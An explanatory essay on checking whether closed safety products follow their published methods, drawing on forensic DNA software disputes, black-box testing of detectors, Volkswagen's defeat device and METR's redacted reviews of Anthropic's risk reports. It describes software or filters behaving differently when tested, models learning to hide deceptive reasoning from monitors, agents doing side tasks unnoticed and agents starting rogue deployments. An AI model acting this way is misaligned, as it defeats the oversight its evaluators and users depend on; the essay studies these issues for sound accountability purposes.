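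Companies might respond by publishing vaguer papers, which would make their methods harder to check just as checking became affordable. They would have less reason to do this if most of a product's value lay outside the published method. OpenFold's data cost far more than an agent could save by writing the code, and the same may be true of a filter company's collection of real attacks.

### How much a rebuild should change a reader's mind

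A successful rebuild is usually more informative than a failed one. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that Tollgate's method is sound. If it is, a competent team working from the paper has a 65% chance of success, which is close to Raff's overall rate. If it isn't, the team has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed by luck or through a testing mistake. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how the reasoning works. After a success, the probability that the method is sound rises to about 98%:

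(0.8 × 0.65) / (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

After a failure, it falls only to about 60%:

(0.8 × 0.35) / (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.60

After one failed attempt to rebuild a published design, the method is still more likely to be sound than not, because papers so often leave out something important. A second failure by another team would add less evidence against the method than it seems to, since both teams might lack the same detail.

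Outsiders learn more from a failed rebuild when the company answers their questions. If its answers raised the chance of rebuilding a sound method to 90%, a failure would lower the probability that the method is sound to about 30%. A company that refuses to answer can always blame a failed rebuild on a missing detail, and outsiders cannot prove it wrong.

People can also disagree about whether a rebuild has succeeded. Collins and Evans argue that this judgement depends partly on tacit knowledge and other context. If a rebuilt Tollgate blocks 90% of forbidden requests instead of 95%, the company may call it a botched copy, while the rebuilders may take it as proof that the company exaggerated. Outside teams can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance what result would count as success, as Raff did with his 75% rule.

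None of these calculations apply to the filter that Tollgate's company sells, because even a perfect rebuild cannot show whether the company followed its own paper. The rebuilt filters would give customers something to compare the product with, but someone would have to examine the product itself to check that it matches the published design.

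## Whether the product does what the published method says

Courts have looked most closely at whether a product follows its published method in cases about forensic DNA software. Crime laboratories use these programs when a sample, such as a swab from a gun, contains DNA from several people that an analyst cannot separate by eye. The makers describe their statistical methods in journals and testimony but usually keep the code closed. Defence experts have obtained the code in several cases, so there is a record of what experts find and miss when they inspect it.

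The programs compare two explanations of the DNA data, E. In the prosecution's explanation, Hp, the suspect contributed to the sample. In the defence's, Hd, some unknown person did instead. The program reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

A ratio above 1 is evidence against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 is evidence in the suspect's favour. Programs typically calculate a ratio for each of several places in the genome, called loci, and multiply the ratios together. If three loci give ratios of 10, 5 and 0.1, the combined ratio is 5, which is weak evidence against the suspect. If the program leaves out the third locus, the combined ratio is 50.

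### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner's office developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, in 2010. It tested the program on 439 mixtures of known composition and won approval from the state's forensic science commission. ProPublica reports that the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017 and long kept the code from defence lawyers.

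One group of defence lawyers wrote their own version of FST with help from college interns. According to CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, their version matched FST on many of the office's test samples but gave different answers on some. The lawyers could not tell whether the mistake was theirs or the office's.

In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to give the code to the defence in one case. The experts who read it found a function that contradicted the office's publications and sworn testimony. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, explains that for each of four population groups, the function adds up the frequencies of the DNA variants observed at a locus. If the total reaches 97% in any group, FST drops that locus without telling the analyst.

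The office had put FST into service in April 2011, withdrawn it almost immediately for repairs, and brought it back in June with changes that included this function. It did not tell the state commission. An assistant director later swore that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that Judge Caproni eventually lifted the secrecy order at a news organisation's request, which let anyone download the code. Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function switched on and off, and found that the function dropped data from 104 of the office's own 439 test samples (23.7%).

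The conformity claim was therefore false, but the effect on innocent people is less clear. Matthews and colleagues compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people whose DNA was not in them, and concluded that the function skewed results towards implicating such people. But their table of final results shows no overall increase in wrong implications. FST wrongly pointed towards a non-contributor in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons with the function on, and 23 with it off. Five of the 23 differed between the two settings, so the function could still have mattered a great deal to a particular defendant.

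In 2022, the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed a defendant's convictions in *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat*. According to Midpage's case summary, *State of New Jersey v. Rochat*, one reason was that prosecutors had not shown that FST was generally accepted among scientists.

### The coding errors in STRmix

New York replaced FST with STRmix, a program whose developers publish a list of its faults. The best-known fault was discovered in December 2014, when Queensland's health department reported a problem with a case. The developers' statement, STRmix (2016), says the fault affected only certain mixtures of three or four people and usually changed the ratio by a factor of about ten. The developers sent out a corrected version within a week, and a newspaper reported the story in March 2015.

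Laboratories in South Australia and New Zealand then searched more than 20,000 earlier results and found 22 that met the conditions for the fault. In the worst South Australian example, the corrected program lowered the ratio from about 13 million to about 500,000. Part of that drop was ordinary variation between runs, and both figures are strong evidence against the suspect. Queensland reissued 24 expert statements, all before the cases came to trial.

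STRmix (2021), a later reply to critics, explains how people found 14 such faults. Users or developers noticed three because a result looked strange, and found the other eleven by calculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the answers. Outside reviewers had inspected the code three times and found none of the faults, although some were present at the time.

The developers have an interest in playing down code review, but their account is specific enough to check. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen faults and the versions each one affected. The developers say that their published formulas, and the diagnostic figures the program prints with each result, have allowed users to keep checking it. A published method can therefore help outsiders who don't have the code test whether a product follows the method, provided the product shows enough of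 how it reached its results.

### TrueAllele in *State v. Pickett*

Cybergenetics, which makes a competing program called TrueAllele, has been more reluctant to disclose its code. In April 2017, police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked Pickett's DNA to a revolver and a ski mask that police found along the route of the chase. Pickett's lawyers asked to see the source code before cross-examining the prosecution's expert, Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company.

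Perlin replied that the defence did not need the source code. He said the company had published its method, and more than 30 validation studies had tested the program, many of them on mixtures whose contributors the testers knew. The defence could also try TrueAllele online. He added that the code had about 170,000 lines, which would take someone reading ten lines an hour about eight and a half years. At least ten other groups had developed similar software, so a leak would be valuable to competitors. Cybergenetics offered only a supervised inspection, at which notes had to be handwritten, and any breach of confidentiality would carry an automatic $1 million penalty.

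In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the state to provide TrueAllele's code and development records under a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and how they may use it. The court relied on a 2016 report in which the US president's science advisers asked for independent checks of whether the methods of such programs were valid and whether the software carried them out correctly. The court found that nobody independent had checked whether TrueAllele's software carried out its methods correctly. Only seven of the 36 validation studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh.

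The judges also explained why ordinary testing is weaker for these programs than for a breathalyser, whose reading a laboratory can compare with a blood sample. A laboratory knows whose DNA it put in a mixture, but no one knows whether the correct ratio is ten thousand or ten million. Tests can therefore show that a program usually points towards the right people, but they can't show directly that the ratio juries hear is correct.

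Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. Eighteen other courts had refused to order access, but the judges gave those rulings little weight because many had relied on Perlin's own testimony and on one another.

The judges were less careful with the STRmix example. Early in the opinion, they wrote that analysts had discovered its errors after a court forced the company to reveal its code. Much later, they acknowledged that testing had found the errors first. Prosecutors asked for reconsideration thirteen days after the ruling, arguing in part that it relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). But the case for access does not depend on STRmix, because code review did uncover FST's hidden function.

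### Later rulings on TrueAllele

In March 2021, The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reported that one defence team had won an electronic copy of TrueAllele's code that it could run and test. A federal court in Pennsylvania also let experts examine the code in *United States v. Ellis*, but the defendant pleaded guilty, so their findings were never tested at trial.

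One of those experts later testified for Hunter Anderson, whom federal prosecutors had charged with illegally possessing a gun. TrueAllele had calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA. In March 2026, a federal appeals court held that a jury could have heard this evidence even though Anderson's lawyers had not received the code. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) said that federal law requires a method to be testable and reliable enough, and that the defence had the means to test TrueAllele. It had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running the program and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it with.

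Cybergenetics had also run Anderson's data through five programs made by others, and all five gave similar ratios. This is good evidence for this one result, since unrelated programs are unlikely to share a coding error. It does not show how TrueAllele would handle a different sample.

Bove noted that the expert from *Ellis* had identified no specific fault in TrueAllele's code. This counts slightly in the program's favour, but the expert wanted more access than he received, and a protective order covered what he saw. The defence could have asked that court to relax the order but did not.

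The New Jersey appeals court considered what a defendant may see before a trial judge rules on reliability, while the federal appeals court considered whether the evidence was reliable enough without the code. The federal court also looked for acceptance among forensic DNA specialists and declined to require it among software engineers, whose main concern is whether code does what its designers intended.

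The federal approach is more common. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele and nine appellate decisions that upheld such rulings. In *State v. Caneiro* (2025), the Superior Court of New Jersey refused to exclude results from STRmix, whose makers already offer their code to defence experts under a confidentiality agreement.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

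A similar dispute in Houston was about whether teachers could check their own performance scores. The city's school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The software company SAS had described the general statistical approach but kept its code secret, even from the district.

In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The district admitted that it did not audit the teachers' scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own with the information they had. A teacher could therefore have lost a job because of a typing error or a bug that nobody noticed. Correcting one teacher's score could also change the scores of others.

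The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use at all. He was concerned that a teacher could not check whether SAS had calculated a particular score correctly. He did not think SAS had to reveal its code, because if a public body cannot use a secret algorithm fairly, a court can bar its use without forcing disclosure. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

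### Whether criminal courts should protect trade secrets

Some courts have let software makers withhold trade secrets from defendants under a rule of evidence called a privilege. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued that criminal courts should not recognise this privilege. Trade secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking valuable information unfairly. A defence expert who reads code under a court order is not competing with anyone, so the privilege gives the owner more protection than trade secret law does.

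Wexler also argued that courts already have the tools they need. A judge can refuse a request for irrelevant material and punish anyone who leaks what they were allowed to see. Civil courts routinely handle source code this way, even in disputes between direct competitors. As the New Jersey judges pointed out, a standard protective order for patent cases in northern California contains no automatic fine like the one Cybergenetics wanted.

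The makers object on commercial grounds that a protective order can fail, and that a leaked program cannot be made secret again. This is a real risk for a company with one main product. But STRmix's developers have let outsiders inspect their code and still sell the program widely, so controlled access evidently need not ruin a business. Matthews and colleagues add that a maker keeps a large advantage once courts are used to its results.

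The vendors' scientific reply is stronger. Cybergenetics' *US v. Anderson* (2024) complains that Anderson's lawyers argued about source code but refused to test the software they received. Code review did miss faults in STRmix that testing found, and few experts have time to read 170,000 lines of code. These are reasons for the defence to test the program as well as read the code, but they don't justify a trade secret privilege, because the experts who examined FST found in its code what the lawyers' own rebuilt version had only suggested.

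### Testing closed software from outside

Most people who want to check a safety tool have no court order. They can still measure its performance through black-box testing, but this reveals little about whether the tool follows the published method.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face-recognition software this way. Developers send NIST a compiled program, which has been translated into computer instructions that are hard for people to read. NIST runs it on its own machines with photographs the developers have not seen. It counts false matches, where the software treats two people as the same person, and false non-matches, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

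For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million images of about 8.5 million people. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. NIST found this without needing anyone's code, but the tests required a huge collection of labelled photographs, which few outside testers have.

NIST published a similar test of six age estimators in 2024, using about 11.5 million photographs from government records. On visa photographs, the lowest average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces. NIST also measured how often the software judged someone under 18 to be at least 25, an age some shops use as a safety margin, because websites cannot tell from an average error how many 16-year-olds would pass as adults.

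These results apply to the version a developer submitted. A company could sell a smaller, faster version under the same name, and NIST's report would not show the difference.

Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago ran a smaller test of AI-text detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They collected 1,992 human-written passages from six kinds of text, including news articles, novels, reviews and CVs, and had four language models produce AI versions. They ran the texts through three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one based on the RoBERTa model.

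The study measured each detector's false positive rate, the share of human texts it labels as AI, and its false negative rate, the share of AI texts it misses. The commercial products did much better than the open-source detector, which wrongly flagged roughly a third or more of human passages. Pangram had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages. It was also the only detector to keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing many more AI texts.

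Jabarian and Imas also rewrote AI passages with StealthGPT, a tool for disguising machine-written text. Pangram still caught most of them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Newer language models have replaced the four in the study, so the exact rates are out of date. But the study shows that a closed detector can outperform an open one, and that outsiders can establish this without inspecting either.

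### What a test without errors can show

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 human-written texts through a detector and gets no false alarms. The true false alarm rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 1,000 correct results in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The test is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, an upper limit that can be estimated by dividing 3 by the number of trials. At that rate, if universities ran a million honest essays through this detector, it could wrongly flag about 3,000 of them.

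| Human texts tested, with no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the rate | Possible false alarms per million human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bound applies separately to each group a tester wants to make a claim about. The 1,992 human passages in the Chicago study are enough to support a false alarm rate below 0.5%, since that takes about 600 texts without a false alarm. But the study has an average of only about 330 passages for each kind of text. Even with no false alarms on 330 CVs, the bound would be about 0.9%, which is too high to support the 0.5% claim for an employer that screens only CVs.

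Tollgate's advertised 0.5% rate of wrongly blocked requests needs the same caution. If the company tested 1,000 harmless requests and the filter blocked five, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is slightly above 1%. A customer with a million harmless requests a day might see 10,000 wrongful blocks instead of 5,000.

This kind of test cannot confirm very small error rates. The prosecution's expert put the chance of a false match as strong as Anderson's at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody could confirm that by counting errors, because it would take about 440 trillion comparisons without a mistake. Such a figure has to come from a statistical model, and it is only as reliable as the model and the code that implements it.

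### When real use differs from the test

The calculation assumes that the test texts are a random sample of the texts the detector will be used on. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, seven detectors rarely misjudged essays by American schoolchildren, but on average wrongly flagged about 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Adding more American essays to the test would have narrowed the error bound without revealing the problem. Detectors have improved since then, but a buyer still has to ask who wrote the test texts.

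DNA tests can go wrong in the same way. Most of the programs assume that the people in a mixture are unrelated, and Matthews and colleagues warn that this assumption fails in many real cases. According to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a federal judge excluded DNA evidence in 2025 partly because six relatives had used the same comforter, which made the testing unusually complex, and because the laboratory had gaps in its capability. Good results on mixtures from strangers would not have shown whether the laboratory could handle a sample like this one.

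Software can also change its behaviour abruptly between two similar inputs. FST used a locus whose variants added up to 96.9% and ignored one that reached 97%. A test set with no samples near a threshold like that could miss the effect.

A test result can also become outdated without anyone outside the company knowing. STRmix's developers fixed a fault involving very large numbers in version 2.3, then accidentally reintroduced it in later versions while making the code more efficient. Because they number their versions and publish the software's faults, a laboratory can work out which results to recheck. A customer of a hosted filter, by contrast, may not know that the company has replaced the model. Rerunning the same few thousand requests every week would reveal many such changes, as long as the company could not recognise the requests.

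Software that recognises a test can behave differently outside it, as Volkswagen's did. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to two of its diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other up to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when these matched the official test and turned them down on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

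The official test had measured emissions accurately, but only under conditions that Volkswagen could predict. The road testers exposed the difference without access to any code. To find out how the software worked, Moritz Contag and colleagues had to extract it from the cars. In *How They Did It* (2017), they report finding code that compared a car's journey with the published test routine.

A dishonest filter company could do something similar by sending requests to a larger, more expensive model when they come from a known evaluator's account or resemble a public benchmark. Testers can guard against this by buying ordinary accounts, writing new questions and mixing them with normal traffic. The company would then have to use the larger model for real customers too if it wanted to use it for the tests.

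### The case for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the best-known argument against relying only on inputs and outputs. Its main point is that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. An evaluator with the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failure, but one without them has to search largely by trial and error. Black-box testers also cannot examine a system's parts separately, so they may not know whether the model refused a request or a filter stopped it.

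Casper and colleagues add that a model's explanation of an answer may not match how it produced the answer, and that a list of bad outputs does little to help developers find the cause. They ask for access to weights and internal activity, and for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data, code and internal test results. Outside-the-box access is often more useful for checking whether a product follows its published method. An evaluator cannot easily tell from the weights whether a company followed its published recipe for generating training examples, but the company's records might show it.

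A year later, Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compared black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope. They argued that a model may behave differently across settings, and that only inspecting its internal workings can reveal harmful abilities that the tested setting does not bring out. They also described intermediate access, in which evaluators see some internal signals but not the whole model. The three levels of disclosure that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed in 2026 continue this line of work.

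Tlaie and Farrell concede that black-box tests have found real risks, and some of the methods they recommend, such as attacking a model with hostile prompts, need no inside access. They survey techniques and do not measure how many more faults an evaluator finds with each extra level of access. Even after an evaluator finds a worrying pattern inside a model, learning how often the product fails still requires a test on realistic inputs.

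The STRmix record is some of the best evidence for intermediate access, though it comes from a program with explicit formulas. People found eleven of its fourteen faults by checking intermediate results, after the final ratio and a reading of the code had failed to reveal them. An evaluator could examine Tollgate similarly if the company supplied, for each test request, the text that reached the model, the score, the threshold and a record of who or what made the final decision. The evaluator would then detect a secret translation step on the first request in Swahili, and would learn of the night shift from the first verdict that a person had changed.

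## Inspection by outsiders who may not publish all they see

An evaluator who examined Tollgate's scores, thresholds and staffing records would learn what the company wants to keep secret. Companies usually grant such access only if they keep some control over what becomes public. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, studies the material and writes a review. The company reads the review before publication and redacts anything that would reveal a secret.

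Suppose the evaluator discovers that human reviewers correct Tollgate's verdicts at night. The company might redact the details but let the evaluator write that the product departs from the published method in a way that changes its error rates. Customers would then know that the conformity claim was false, though not why. If the company could redact that sentence too, customers might read the review as approval. Even a heavily redacted review can be useful if the evaluator can publish its conclusion and warn readers when important evidence is missing.

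METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has worked under several versions of this arrangement. It mostly reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe, not individual filters or watermarks, but those arguments rely partly on safety tools such as programs that monitor AI agents.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage human work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had given METR the full report, the redacted version it planned to publish, and a critique by its own staff.

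METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing out deceptive reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its reasoning from the programs that monitor it. Anthropic first answered that there had been only negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

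Other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown.

METR assessed the redactions by asking four questions:

- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
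- Were its stated reasons accurate?
- Did the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Did any of them matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found the redactions small and justified. The only ones that affected its assessment concerned how far the two models differed from earlier ones. METR recommended a summary of this material, and the final report described the kind of information METR had received. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing.

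The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, covered Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages that it had removed from the public version. It had labelled four of these redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety.

METR broadly accepted these labels, with two reservations. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Redacting the public safety passage also protected the company's operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk, but that the company could have released part of one with little downside. California's SB 53 does not require any outsider to compare a redaction's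 label with the hidden text.

Anthropic privately told METR that one experiment, which tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught.

METR could have made one of its more telling criticisms without access to confidential material. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic's public documentation showed that five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

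METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic could veto publication of the review altogether, which gave it more power than an ordinary right to redact. It did not use the veto, but METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed between models. METR said that none of its main conclusions depended on the missing detail, and that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

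Two months later, METR (2026) published a less favourable review of another Anthropic report, about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists further confidential evidence that Anthropic supplied, including the survey questions and details of its follow-up with participants. METR, at least, can therefore still publicly criticise a company that gives it access.

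### The four-company report

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with confidential information about how it monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

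The companies could decide which of their confidential facts appeared in the report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. Until they approved the release of confidential information, they could also withdraw without any announcement.

A silent exit can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose that ten companies join a review and three have serious problems. If two of those three withdraw, readers see serious problems at one company in eight, or 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%. Readers of METR's report cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

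METR was candid about other compromises. It depends on good relations with the companies, which affected the terms it offered and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a customer choosing between them might have wanted those comparisons.

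### When most of the key evidence is missing

On November 5, 2026, METR published its most detailed inspection of a single company so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation with about 15 staff interviews and internal data on computing, staffing and model performance. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

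METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

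Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

Readers know this because the agreement let METR say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. If an evaluator can give such a warning and does not, readers can infer that it thought nothing important was missing. The company also has a reason to redact less, since removing key evidence will bring a public warning.

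The right has limits. METR decides what counts as important, and in the four-company report it mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. The unmentioned redactions included some interesting supporting details. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not examine it to form their own.

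| Review | Company's power over publication | Did redactions matter to METR's conclusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Review of METR's text before publication; no changes made | Only those about differences between models |
| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | Little |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Approval of confidential facts, but not of the report; silent exit | Not significantly, except where noted |
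| Pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Yes, most of the most informative evidence |

METR's right to warn readers became more important as the redactions grew. Readers could follow most of the argument in the two sabotage reviews without the missing passages, but in November they had to take much more on trust.

The same inspection also shows what an outsider can reveal without publishing all the evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private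 figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it was not clearly false. Only someone who had read both could point this out. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its companion review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

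### The dispute over publication rights

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, which were still changing.

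The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, they discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Both measures would make leaks less likely but inspections worse. A watched evaluator may find it harder to get frank answers from staff, and the company can learn which tests to prepare for. An evaluator who sees only one company has less to compare it with.

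The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. It also disclosed that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

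METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames and trains new staff by asking them awkward questions. Under its rules, staff should also not use non-public information to comment on AI companies, and should avoid sweeping statements about them outside official communications. These precautions protect secrets, but some of the best-informed outsiders therefore say less in public debate than they otherwise could.

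Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some of it, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

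The November assessment was an early test of that promise. METR published its conclusions, including some that Anthropic might not have welcomed, so the company arguably kept Amodei's commitment about key findings. But the public received much less of the evidence, and a company that gives up control over an evaluator's conclusions can still decide how well others can check them.

### Parliament asks for the missing pages

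On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused on December 4. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers.

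White also conceded the main objection to the redactions: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The letter called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing and said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

The worry about accelerating other developers could be about safety, profit or both. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against that. Keeping these methods secret also protects Anthropic's lead. Here too, outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

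Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. As of December 5, Anthropic had not publicly answered.

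Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds that Anthropic gave, because a confidential copy would not help rivals unless it leaked. The committee would need secure storage and probably technical advisers, but unlike METR, it would be a reviewer that Anthropic did not choose.

### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Some evaluators also want to publish more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for this six weeks before the November assessment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditors "verifying" that companies are adequately managing the risk of losing control of AI, because the companies' claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She concludes that outside investigators should work more like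 scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help decide what counts as safe enough. The public could also judge the evaluators, which is hard when they publish only a verdict, because a careful investigation then looks much the same as a careless or overly friendly one.

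Readers would still have to trust the evaluator to report truthfully what it saw, but they could look at the evidence and disagree with its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

METR does not fully meet this standard itself. Cotra acknowledges that when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in August 2026, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She thinks limited staff time and the need to protect companies' intellectual property make complete openness impossible. An outsider can therefore assess METR's method but can't confirm that METR carried it out correctly, much as a customer can read Tollgate's paper but not its code.

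Her argument also leaves a difficult boundary to draw between evidence that could help competitors make their agents safer, such as how a company monitors its own, and evidence that could help them build more powerful models, such as how it trains models faster. Some evidence does both, and this is more likely when it reveals more about the pace of AI research.

### The case for confidential audits

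*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most advanced AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Companies' checks of their own work cannot justify that trust either, it argues. It proposes that independent auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

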